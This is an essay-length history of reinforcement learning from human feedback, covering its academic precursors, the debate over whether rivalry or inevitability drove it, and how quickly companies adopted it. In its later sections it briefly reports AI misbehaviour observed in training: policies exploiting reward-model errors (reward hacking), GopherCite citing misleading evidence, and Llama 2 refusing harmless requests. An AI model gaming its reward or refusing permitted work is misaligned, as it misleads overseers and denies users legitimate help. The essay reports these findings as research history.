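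In a different reply, another commenter offered a plausible compromise, guessing that RLHF is only modestly better than supervised fine-tuning at producing good answers but has a larger advantage in avoiding bad ones. Companies may care more about avoiding bad answers when they decide whether to release a product, because a few offensive answers can badly damage a well-known company. This would explain how RLHF could be commercially important even if most users would hardly notice the difference in ordinary answers. RLHF would also help large companies most, since they have the most to lose from a scandal.

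### The release of ChatGPT and Google's response

Rivalry seems to have affected when OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, Altman pushed for the launch because he wanted to beat competitors and see how people would use the chatbot, although some staff worried it was not ready. More than a million people tried it within days.

But fear of competitors could only speed up the release of something that was nearly finished. OpenAI had already published how it trained InstructGPT and, a few days earlier, had released text-davinci-003, a model it trained with RLHF, to developers. Altman's decision changed when the public first encountered RLHF, perhaps by weeks or months, but the method was already more than five years old.

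Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's competitors were in no great hurry to match it. Habryka wrote that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind, which in September 2022 described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF. But DeepMind did not release Sparrow to the public, and the gap between the two releases was about two and a half years, not the year and a half Habryka gave. During that time, any competitor could have read how OpenAI trained its models.

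By 4 February 2023, investors in Google's parent company, Alphabet, were waiting for its answer to ChatGPT, and the Chinese search company Baidu reportedly planned to add a chatbot to its search engine in March, according to The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* (2023). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, two days later, and Microsoft presented Bing's the day after that. Google had been able to read about RLHF since 2017, when its own subsidiary helped write the first paper, but it announced a rival to ChatGPT less than ten weeks after that product became popular.

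This is the best evidence for the rivalry view, but it concerns the spread of the technology, not its invention. Even here, companies seem to have copied the product more than OpenAI's training method. Google built the first version of Bard on LaMDA, which had not used RLHF in early 2022, although Google may have changed the training before Bard's release. If Branwen guessed right about Sydney, Microsoft also released a chatbot before settling whether to use RLHF. Competition gave companies a reason to want a chatbot that behaved well in public, and they already knew one way to build it because OpenAI had published its method.

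Rivalry therefore explains the spread of RLHF better than its invention or first commercial use. It explains why OpenAI exists and probably why the company released ChatGPT when it did. Between those events, the people who developed the method did so for other reasons, and the people who turned it into a product were trying to satisfy customers.

### A race to the top

Competition could in principle also spread methods that make AI safer. Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in early 2021, calls this a "race to the top". If customers and potential employees come to value one company's good safety practice, other companies have a reason to copy it. The first company then loses its advantage but achieves its aim of making the practice normal.

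Brockman had a similar idea in January 2018. He told Musk that the "moral high ground" was OpenAI's biggest tool, and that OpenAI should keep other organizations "honest and open via leading by example". He also wanted it to put more effort into safety, which he said other institutions used as a "fig leaf".

This argument works only if a safety-minded company is competitive enough for others to notice what it does. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei says that Anthropic treats large models almost as infrastructure, like a computing cluster, and that what a developer does on top of them determines whether they are safe. On this view, Anthropic has to build models as large as its competitors' to show those companies a better way to train their own.

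Safety researchers developed RLHF and competitors copied it, but its spread is a poor test of the race-to-the-top argument because RLHF also made products better. A company that cared only about profit would have had enough reason to adopt it. A better test would be a practice that costs a company money and does not help it sell anything, such as delaying a release until it is safer.

Anthropic did delay a release. "Decoding Intentions", an October 2023 paper that Helen Toner co-wrote while on OpenAI's board, praised the company for this, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The paper contrasted the delay with the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". Altman was displeased with it. If the paper was right, companies in early 2023 were copying OpenAI's speed rather than Anthropic's restraint.

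## The case that the method would have appeared anyway

If somebody was going to build RLHF anyway, collaboration and rivalry explain little. By 2017 several university groups had spent years training agents on human judgements, but only on small problems. Deep RL had just begun to solve much harder problems, so someone only had to combine the two approaches. Language models would also have created a need for the method sooner or later, because nobody can write a reward function for a good answer. On this view, Christiano and Amodei were early, and other researchers would have published the method without them.

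The general idea of a teacher training a machine with rewards is nearly as old as computing. In the talk *Machine learning and the expert in the loop*, Sebag (2014) quoted Alan Turing's suggestion that a teacher could organise an intelligent machine with only two inputs, one of them for pleasure or reward. Because this describes almost any kind of RL, the better evidence comes from researchers who had a model learn a person's judgements and then used that model to train an agent.

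### Learning from human judgements before 2017

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced one such system, TAMER, in 2009. A person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts, and TAMER learns to predict these reactions. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues explain in *Programming by Feedback* (2014) that TAMER assigns each reaction to several of the agent's recent actions because people react slightly late. TAMER's predictions served as a learned substitute for the reward function eight years before the joint paper. However, Christiano and colleagues point out that TAMER's tasks were much simpler than theirs and that an agent could learn them relatively quickly.

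The closest predecessors came from a French group, Riad Akrour and his doctoral supervisors Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, who wanted to train swarms of small robots. An engineer knows what the swarm should do but not what each robot should do, so she can neither write a reward for one robot nor demonstrate the right behaviour. She can still say which of two attempts looks better. In 2011 they published *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, a method in which the robot demonstrates a policy, the engineer ranks it against earlier ones, a program learns to predict her rankings, and the robot uses the predictions to find a better policy to demonstrate next.

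The program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into typical situations and describes each demonstration by the share of time spent in each. Its estimate of a demonstration's value is a weighted sum:

$$J(\mu) = \sum_i w_i\, \mu_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the share of time spent in situation $i$, and $w_i$ is how good that situation seems to be. Suppose one robot spends 70 percent of its time facing a wall and 30 percent facing open floor, another spends 20 percent facing a wall and 80 percent facing open floor, and the expert prefers the second. With weights of −1 for walls and +1 for open floor, the robots score −0.4 and 0.6, which matches the expert's choice. The program searches for small weights that score each preferred demonstration at least one point above the alternative, with some allowance for exceptions.

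The group tested this with a robot navigating a maze and with two robots that had to synchronize their movements. The expert's time was the main constraint. The researchers wanted to need only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings, so the next paper was about asking the expert better questions.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, chose each new demonstration by how much the expert could expect to gain from seeing it. If $u^*$ is the best demonstration so far and $u$ is a candidate, the candidate's expected utility of selection is

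$$\text{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(\langle w, u\rangle,\ \langle w, u^*\rangle)\big]$$

The angle brackets stand for the same weighted sum as before, and the average is over all the weights that fit the expert's answers so far. Suppose the best demonstration is worth 5. One candidate is equally likely to be worth 4.5 or 5.5, and another is equally likely to be worth 1 or 8. The second is worse on average, but the expert can reject it if it turns out badly. The second candidate's expected utility of selection is 6.5, against 5.25 for the first, so it is the better one to show.

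Calculating this exactly took too much computation, so the researchers used an approximation. They tested APRIL on two standard problems. One was getting a car to the top of a mountain, and the other was choosing drug doses over 12 months to shrink a simulated tumour without poisoning the patient. On both, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with an expert's demonstration.

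These problems were tiny. The policies were neural networks with two inputs and one output, and the larger had 397 parameters. A program simulated the expert, for example by preferring the treatment that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. The results show that a few rankings can contain enough information to learn a policy, but not that a person would provide those rankings reliably.

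In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli of Oregon State University came closer to the 2017 system in one respect, because they asked for comparisons between short runs instead of whole attempts. Christiano and colleagues write that their way of collecting feedback closely follows this work. But the Oregon method assumed that an expert judges behaviour by its distance from an ideal policy, and the answers in its experiments came from the researchers' model of the expert. Both runs in a pair also had to start from the same state, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but hard with a physical robot.

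The French group dealt with unreliable experts next. In *Programming by Feedback*, they assumed that a person always chooses correctly when one option is better by more than some margin $\delta$. If the difference $z$ is smaller than that, the probability that she prefers the first option is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\delta}$$

With a margin of 1 and a difference of 0.5, she would choose the better option 75 percent of the time. The 2017 joint paper instead combined the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed rate of random answers. By 2014, published work contained the comparisons, the learned reward, the short clips and a model of human error, but no single system had all of them working on a hard task with real people.

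### How large the remaining step was

Christiano and colleagues say they followed the basic approach of the French group's academic work from 2012 and 2014. They describe the remaining difference as one of scale, since the earlier work dealt with four degrees of freedom and hand-coded features, while theirs dealt with robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and games with no hand-coded features.

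In the French group's 2011 and 2012 papers, the program found the typical situations by clustering the robot's own data, so "hand-coded features" is not quite a fair description of at least that work. Akrour and colleagues stress that the clustering needed no knowledge of the task. The difficulty was that the number of clusters grows exponentially with the complexity of the data, which was manageable for a few sensors but unworkable for images of a game screen. A weighted sum of situations is also too simple for many goals. Deep neural networks solved both problems, and by 2017 they were widely available.

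The joint paper was cruder than its predecessors in some ways. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, calls it one of the first deep versions of preference-based RL, which he treats as the same thing as RLHF, and lists the "concessions" made to scale up. For example, the system showed people clips of the agent's recent behaviour instead of designing new behaviour to show them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to choose questions by the expected value of the answers, citing the 2012 French paper, but leave this to future work.

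Akrour says that current deep methods need more than 500 judgements, orders of magnitude more than the older methods with carefully chosen questions. He considers this unrealistic for his own project, which is to give farmers personal advice about crops. The older methods aimed to use as little of an expert's time as possible, so someone trying to improve them by that standard might not have built the 2017 system. Building it required accepting thousands of comparisons and then showing that short clips made them quick to make.

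Akrour himself had stopped working on the problem. After finishing his doctorate in 2014, he spent more than six years in Darmstadt, mainly on other questions in RL and robotics. This is a reason to doubt that the academic groups were about to take the last step, although one researcher's career is limited evidence. Others continued, and Christiano and colleagues cite ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on RL from human ratings or rankings. They also place their work within a "recent trend" of moving reward learning to large neural networks, and list several papers from 2016 and 2017 that used such networks to learn rewards from demonstrations.

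In September 2017 Garrett Warnell, Peter Stone and two colleagues released *Deep TAMER*, which combined the 2009 TAMER approach with a deep network. With 15 minutes of feedback from a person, it learned to play the Atari game Bowling directly from the screen. It used approval and disapproval instead of comparisons, and it came out three months after the joint paper, so it can't show exactly what would have happened without that paper. But it continued research that began before the joint paper, which suggests that somebody would have demonstrated deep learning from human feedback on Atari within a year or two.

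### Text, outside OpenAI

Researchers elsewhere were also developing the techniques needed to apply the method to language. The KL penalty that OpenAI adopted in 2019 came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues. In *Sequence Tutor* (2017), they took a network trained to imitate melodies and used RL to make it follow rules of music theory, with a penalty for moving too far from the original network. The new melodies obeyed the rules much better and still resembled the songs the network had learned from. This wasn't RLHF, because the reward came from written rules rather than human feedback. But in 2019, Jaques and different colleagues used the same penalty to train chatbots on signs of how people felt in conversation, such as the sentiment of their replies.

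Work in machine translation came closer still to the method. Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler, in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), collected human judgements of 800 translations. They fitted a model to predict the ratings, then used it to train a translation system with RL. The system improved by more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to a human translation. Unlike OpenAI's researchers, they found five-point ratings easier to learn from than comparisons.

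The nearest match to OpenAI's work was a summarisation project led from Darmstadt. Florian Böhm and colleagues published *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* in September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models. They fitted a reward model to human ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it to train a summariser with RL. People rated its summaries more highly than those from a system trained on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap. Three of the researchers had published a system in 2018 that learned from a user's comparisons of summaries.

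These papers are the best evidence that RLHF would have reached text without OpenAI. The researchers could have read the joint paper, but Kreutzer and Riezler had been training translation systems on simulated feedback before it appeared. But none of these groups had a language model that could do many tasks for the public. They used human feedback to improve one system at one job, and getting from that to ChatGPT was a big step.

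Amodei has since said that OpenAI scaled up its language models because the early ones weren't smart enough to use RLHF on. If that was even part of the reason, then without the 2017 project, the better models that would supposedly have led someone to the method anyway might also have arrived later. Google and others were training large language models too, so the delay need not have been long.

### Christiano and Habryka on who else would have done it

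Christiano came to the method through AI safety. By 2015 he thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by their expected consequences and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He contrasts this with attempts to define human values formally. He and the robotics researchers reached similar plans for different reasons, which suggests that the idea was not hard to find.

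In the 2023 discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano wrote that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". He thought doing it early was still valuable because it let researchers start on the next problems. He also thought it encouraged developers to use a clean method with a reward they could change, when they might otherwise have relied on a collection of hacks.

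Christiano's main example of someone else who would have built RLHF was John Schulman, whose team he believed had made ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in RL and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, a move Christiano thought he would have made even without RLHF. The two also had similar taste in research. Christiano concluded that Schulman would "pretty obviously" have built RLHF or something equally good.

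Habryka was not convinced by this example, replying that Schulman cared about safety too and might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it would make language models easier to sell. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said he would find it more convincing to see RLHF teams at organizations that Christiano had not influenced. He argued that no capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic, which had former OpenAI staff, had built an RLHF system before ChatGPT.

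Schulman's interest is a poor test of whether the method would have appeared anyway. He worked at OpenAI and had co-written the 2016 safety paper with Christiano and Amodei, including its proposal to train agents on predicted rewards. His interest shows that OpenAI didn't need Christiano in particular, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI's safety team had never taken up the idea.

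Habryka's evidence has a different weakness. Even apart from Sparrow, it comes from a period when RLHF had been published but few companies had a chatbot to sell. They may not have needed the method yet, which would fit Christiano's claim that others would have done it "later when it mattered". Still, laboratories that didn't copy a published method were probably not about to invent it. The record from 2020 to 2022 is therefore consistent with Christiano's "sooner or later", but it suggests that the method would have been delayed.

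Habryka also accused defenders of RLHF research of changing their argument. He said they had previously told him the work might well not happen without them. He recalled, though he admitted he might be misremembering, that Christiano had argued RLHF could not be very important commercially, because otherwise people focused on capabilities would already have been working on it. Habryka believed ChatGPT proved this argument wrong. If he was right, companies can miss a valuable method for years, which is a good objection to the view that demand alone would quickly have produced RLHF.

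The two also start from different views of history. Christiano wrote that he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while Habryka sees events as more contingent and random. One case can't settle that, but they could have agreed on more if they had separated RLHF in the strict sense from preference-based training in general. Christiano thought that if developers had not adopted RLHF, it would most likely have been because some hackier method worked just as well.

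OpenAI had already used one such method. According to a commenter in the same discussion, it seems to have made text-davinci-002 by having people rate the model's answers and then training the model to imitate the best ones. This needs no reward model, although some researchers would still call it a form of RL. Christiano also mentioned that future models might predict human judgements well enough that developers wouldn't need to collect new ones. It looks close to inevitable that developers would have used human or predicted preferences in some form, though not necessarily by combining a reward model, RL and a KL penalty.

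### What the joint paper changed

The idea in the joint paper came from others, whom the paper credits. The paper probably made the first version that used deep learning for games and robots appear sooner, but *Deep TAMER* suggests that it was not much sooner. For text, the Darmstadt group had RL with a learned reward working on summaries at about the same time as OpenAI. The time gained is harder to estimate for general-purpose language models, because it depends on how far RLHF was a reason for building them.

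The joint paper's clearest effect was on what people thought was affordable. The earlier papers could not have persuaded researchers who thought human judgements were too expensive, because the tasks were small and programs had often supplied the feedback in place of people. The joint paper used real human feedback, which cost about $60 for a run on an Atari game.

Most companies did not act on this evidence for years, but OpenAI went on to apply the method to language models. That would have been much harder to justify if the cheaper experiments on games had failed.

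## How soon other developers adopted it

DeepMind and Anthropic published work on language models they had trained with RLHF in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. Google, Meta and the others followed after ChatGPT. The adoption lag, the time from a chosen starting date to a developer's first documented use of the method, can therefore be several years or negative, depending on the starting date. Companies can also use a method long before they write about it, so a first publication gives only the latest date they could have started.

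### DeepMind and Anthropic, before ChatGPT

DeepMind's first published language model of this kind was GopherCite, which answers questions and supports each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues built it from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). They write that their approach follows the 2017 paper and OpenAI's language-model papers of 2019 and 2020. The quotations were partly meant to help the raters, since checking a short passage takes much less effort than reading a whole page.

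Nobody had a good set of example answers with quotations, so the researchers prompted Gopher to write tens of thousands and had contractors pick out the good ones. About 5,000 of these became the first training set. Raters then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices and used it to train GopherCite with RL. They ran the whole process four times on short factual questions and twice on questions that needed longer explanations. They used training data only from raters who had agreed with them at least 85 percent of the time on a test.

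Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80 percent of the factual questions and 67 percent of the others. When it could decline the third of the questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90 and 80 percent. But an answer backed by a quotation can still be false, and Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite sometimes chose misleading evidence, even from authoritative sources.

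Anthropic's paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), came out about three weeks later. Crowdworkers chatted with models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help with a task and chose the better reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply to find out how badly the model could behave.

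These two kinds of data conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance at picking the better reply in the other. One trained on both could reward helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of dangerous ones.

Anthropic also updated its reward models and policies about once a week, then gave the new versions to crowdworkers. This was partly a return to the continuous feedback of 2017. The crowdworkers judged that the weekly updates improved the models considerably.

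Bai and colleagues noticed a regularity in how the reward grew. For much of the training, it rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and its starting point $\pi_0$:

$$r - r_0 \approx a\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward at the start and $a$ is a constant for the run. To double its gain in reward, a policy has to move about four times as far from where it began. The researchers also split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy using one of the two models. Both models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit mistakes specific to that model.

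Anthropic saw less of the "alignment tax" that had worried OpenAI. Its small models did worse on standard tests after the training, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when they had to answer without worked examples. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a model without this training, which is as much a commercial argument for the method as a safety one.

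In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings, and asked raters to try to make it break one rule at a time. Alongside the reward model for preferences, they trained a second one to predict when Sparrow had broken a rule. For the RL stage they used A2C, which the 2017 team had used on Atari. Raters trying to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations.

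### Google and Meta had ratings but no RL

Google had trained a large chatbot on human judgements before either of these companies published. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models with up to 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and others labeled whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting. For example, "Me too" is a sensible reply to "I love Eurovision", but it isn't specific because it would fit almost any remark.

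LaMDA learned to predict these labels. In conversation, it wrote several possible replies, discarded those it predicted were unsafe, and gave the best of the rest. Google therefore had two of the three parts of RLHF, human judgements and a learned scorer, but it didn't use RL to train the model to write higher-scoring replies. Meta had stopped at the same point, since Glaese and colleagues note that its BlenderBot 3 chatbot did not use RL either.

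Choosing among finished replies needs no RL software, and a policy that never trains against the scorer has less opportunity to exploit its errors. But the system must write several replies every time someone uses it. Google and Meta could reasonably have thought this trade-off worthwhile in early 2022, when neither was selling a chatbot.

Researchers at Meta later gave another reason for avoiding RL. Many of those who worked on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, had first wanted to rely on example answers because RL was known to be unstable and "seemed a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). This supports Habryka's view that companies can overlook a valuable method that has already been published.

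Google had adopted RLHF by 21 March 2023, when its post *Try Bard and share your feedback* announced that the public could start using its chatbot, Bard. SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* reported that Bard used a new version of LaMDA and that Google had fine-tuned it with RLHF. Manyika and Hsiao (2023) also describe this use of human feedback in *An overview of Bard*, Google's own explanation of the product. Google therefore added RL to LaMDA within fourteen months of its LaMDA paper. Competition with ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, although it isn't known whether this work started before or after ChatGPT's release.

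Google kept the method in its later models. The technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reward models and RLHF. *Gemma* (2024) covers Google's smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download. It describes using the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model to people's comparisons, and credits the 2017 paper and InstructGPT. Google also used a larger model as an automatic judge while tuning the training, partly to catch reward hacking.

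### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, along with the most detailed early account of RLHF from any company that had adopted it. OpenAI had published no paper on ChatGPT, and Google said little about Bard. Touvron and colleagues wrote that chatbot developers were spending heavily on this stage of training without explaining it clearly enough for others to reproduce, and that this was holding back research.

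Meta's researchers started with supervised fine-tuning. They had millions of example answers from outside sources but got better results from a much smaller number written by Meta's own contractors, and they stopped collecting these at 27,540. They then compared 180 of the contractors' answers with the fine-tuned model's and were surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. They decided to have the contractors spend more time comparing answers and less time writing them.

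Those contractors made 1,418,091 comparisons, about 260 times as many as the 2017 team collected for an Atari game. The InstructGPT labelers' 33,000 rankings would have produced fewer comparisons even if every ranking had covered nine answers. Each annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and rated the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better or hardly different. Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches and used its latest models to write the answers, which kept the reward models accurate.

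Meta used the annotators' grades when it trained its reward models. It took InstructGPT's loss and subtracted a margin $m$ from the preferred answer's lead:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the margin $m$ is larger when the annotator saw a larger difference between the two answers. If the preferred answer leads by one point, the loss is about 0.31 with no margin and about 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the two scores further apart.

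Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Detailed instructions for making a bomb might be a helpful answer to the question but are clearly unsafe, and a single model could have trouble learning both standards. During RL, Meta combined the two scores as follows:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is marked as risky or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpful}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

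For example, suppose an answer to an ordinary prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.9 if its safety score is 0.2, but 0.1 if its safety score is 0.1. In Meta's tests, 89 percent of the answers below the safety threshold were unsafe, but 45 percent of unsafe answers scored above it. Meta then rescaled the reward and applied a KL penalty, as OpenAI had done.

The reward models agreed with annotators much more often on clear comparisons than on close ones. The safety model agreed with annotators 94 percent of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55 percent when they saw hardly any difference. Over all its own test comparisons, each reward model agreed with annotators a little under two-thirds of the time. Touvron and colleagues write that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving the chatbot. They suggest that close pairs are harder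 because annotators' choices are subjective and can depend on small details. Annotators also agreed with each other less about such pairs.

Meta went through five versions of the model. For the first four, it had the model write several answers to each prompt, picked the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to imitate it. It added PPO only for the fifth. The third version got worse at writing rhyming poems because it was trained only on the second version's answers. Meta solved this by training on the best answers from all the earlier versions.

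Human raters then compared the largest Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on prompts from a set of about 4,000. They preferred Llama 2-Chat's answer 36 percent of the time and ChatGPT's about 32 percent, and called the rest ties. By Meta's own measure, it had roughly caught up with ChatGPT within eight months of ChatGPT's release. But the prompts did not include coding or reasoning, and ChatGPT scored 78 percent on a separate test of truthfulness, compared with 64 percent for Llama 2-Chat.

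The safety results were good too, although Meta's raters applied Meta's own standards, which probably favoured its models. More than 350 people tried to make the models misbehave. On the smallest model, their successful prompts fell from 1.8 per person per hour to 0.45 after several rounds of improvements. Adding more safety data did not lower the average helpfulness score, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. One of Meta's test prompts for this problem asked for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

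### How long adoption took

Four more developers documented preference-based training in the following six months. Alibaba's first technical report on its Qwen models, in September 2023, described a reward model and PPO. In November, the model card for xAI's Grok-1 mentioned feedback from people and from an earlier model but did not name the algorithm. The French company Mistral trained the chat version of its Mixtral model with DPO in December, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using DPO for its first chat models in January 2024. DeepSeek's V2 report, in May 2024, described RL against learned reward models.

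In the table, the last column lists people who co-wrote the two Atari papers or OpenAI's language-model papers of 2019 and 2020.

| Developer | First documented use | First product | Method | Authors of the 2017–2020 papers on staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | March 2022, GopherCite | None under its own name | RLHF | Irving, Legg |
| Anthropic | April 2022, research assistant | Claude, March 2023 | RLHF | Amodei, Brown |
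| Google | March 2023, Bard | Bard | RLHF | Through DeepMind |
| Meta | July 2023, Llama 2-Chat | Llama 2-Chat | RLHF | None known |
| Alibaba | September 2023, Qwen-Chat | Unclear | RLHF | None known |
| xAI | November 2023, Grok-1 | Grok | Human and AI feedback, algorithm undisclosed | None known |
| Mistral | December 2023, Mixtral Instruct | Mixtral Instruct | DPO | None known |
| DeepSeek | January 2024, DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek Chat | DPO | None known |

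By the time Anthropic released Claude, the company no longer relied on human feedback alone. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a system in which a model judged harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness.

One can measure the lags from the joint paper of June 2017, from OpenAI's release of InstructGPT in January 2022, or from ChatGPT. These are the results in calendar months:

| Developer | From June 2017 | From January 2022 | From November 2022 |
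|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 57 | 2 | −8 |
| Anthropic | 58 | 3 | −7 |
| Google | 69 | 14 | 4 |
| Meta | 73 | 18 | 8 |
| Alibaba | 75 | 20 | 10 |
| xAI | 77 | 22 | 12 |
| Mistral | 78 | 23 | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 79 | 24 | 14 |
| Median | 74 | 19 | 9 |

Changing the starting date shifts every developer's lag by the same amount, so it affects how fast adoption seems but not the order of the developers. The typical developer took more than six years counting from 2017, but only nine months counting from the release of ChatGPT.

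Counting from 2017 makes companies look slower to adopt the method than they were. Language models were still too weak then, and OpenAI didn't apply the method to them until September 2019. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek were founded in 2023, and each documented preference-based training within about eight months, so most of their six-and-a-half-year lag came before they existed.

The early adopters' timing is better measured from OpenAI's September 2019 paper than from the release of InstructGPT in January 2022. DeepMind could hardly have copied InstructGPT in the two months before it published GopherCite, which took six rounds of data collection. It must have started earlier, using what OpenAI had published in 2019 and 2020. DeepMind took 30 months from the 2019 paper and Anthropic took 31, although Anthropic had existed for little more than a year.

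How soon Google and Meta adopted the method is better measured from ChatGPT's release, because both already had chatbots and human ratings but began to document RL only afterward. Six of the eight developers first documented preference-based training in the 14 months after the release, which fits the view that competition spread the method. Competition does not explain why DeepMind and Anthropic adopted it, since they did so before there was a popular chatbot to compete with.

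### How the method travelled

Anthropic and DeepMind, the two other developers that adopted the method before ChatGPT's release, most likely did so because they had hired people who had already built it at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had worked on the 2017 paper, left OpenAI for Anthropic and co-wrote its 2022 paper. Chris Olah, who had co-written the 2016 safety paper, is also a co-author. Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's team for language models, co-wrote the GopherCite paper at DeepMind and is the last author on the Sparrow paper.

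DeepMind also had experience from the Atari papers, although Jan Leike had left for OpenAI in early 2021. Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024, as did John Schulman, who had led the development of PPO. A few people account for much of the method's early history at these three companies.

Staff moves do not fully explain the adoption, however. Anthropic and DeepMind also had large language models and an unusual interest in safety, either of which could have led them to the method. Google had access to DeepMind's knowledge through their shared parent company, but the model in its LaMDA paper was still trained without RL. Access to experts was apparently not enough if the people building the chatbot did not want to use the method.

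Other developers could use the published papers and code. OpenAI released the software for its 2019 experiments, though it had tested that version only on the smallest GPT-2. TRL, an open library that appeared in 2020 and now belongs to the AI company Hugging Face, took the structure of its PPO code from this release. Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat, another open library for RLHF, in April 2023. Such libraries probably helped universities and small companies most, because a developer with thousands of processors has to write much of its own software anyway. Meta, for instance, had to change how its largest models were arranged in memory because generating answers had become about 20 times slower.

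Public data helped more directly. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons with its 2022 paper and its harmlessness comparisons afterwards. Bai and colleagues said they had benefited from OpenAI's summarisation data and hoped releasing such data would become standard practice. Meta used 166,353 of Anthropic's comparisons, along with data from OpenAI, Stanford and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, to train its first reward models while it was still collecting its own data. It kept the outside data in the final mixture because it seemed to do no harm and might make reward hacking harder. Meta released its trained models but not its own 1.4 million comparisons.

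Developers could also buy the labor. Scale AI had supplied labelers to OpenAI for the 2019 experiments, and Meta also got its annotations from outside vendors. Touvron and colleagues warn that the choice of vendor markedly affected the resulting model. Hiring annotators was easy, but a company had to know how to check their work, as OpenAI had learned when its labelers rewarded copying.

Meta and Alibaba are the clearest examples of companies adopting RLHF from publications. Meta took its loss from the InstructGPT paper and its PPO stage from OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries. None of the 2017–2020 authors worked on Llama 2. But Thomas Scialom, who helped lead the project, had published related work on training text generators, and Llama 2 used ideas from two of his 2020 papers. DeepSeek had no known link to the earlier authors either, but it started with DPO, which is easier to set up.

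Mistral had help from people who had used reinforcement learning from human feedback before. Marie-Anne Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril co-wrote both the Llama 2 paper and Mistral's papers. After 2022, staff continued to take their experience to new companies, and some now came from Meta.

Habryka had said he would find Christiano's "sooner or later" argument more convincing if he saw RLHF teams at organizations Christiano had not influenced. Within six months, he could have pointed to Meta. But Meta's team had read OpenAI's papers and seen ChatGPT succeed, so its example shows that a capable company could reproduce the method from publications, which is much easier than inventing it.

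### Is it near-universal?

People often say that nearly all leading language models now use RLHF. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) names GPT-4, Claude and Gemini as models that benefited from it, but this is weak evidence about present practice because all three names date from 2023 and companies have changed their training since. The developers' own documents are better evidence, although most are much vaguer than the Llama 2 paper.

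*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training with supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and RL. It reports that Google used more computation for RL than before and relied more on verifiable rewards and rewards from models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the data for later training and mentions RL, and Google lists the same kinds of data for its open-weight Gemma 4. Google does not specify in these documents how much of the reward comes from people.

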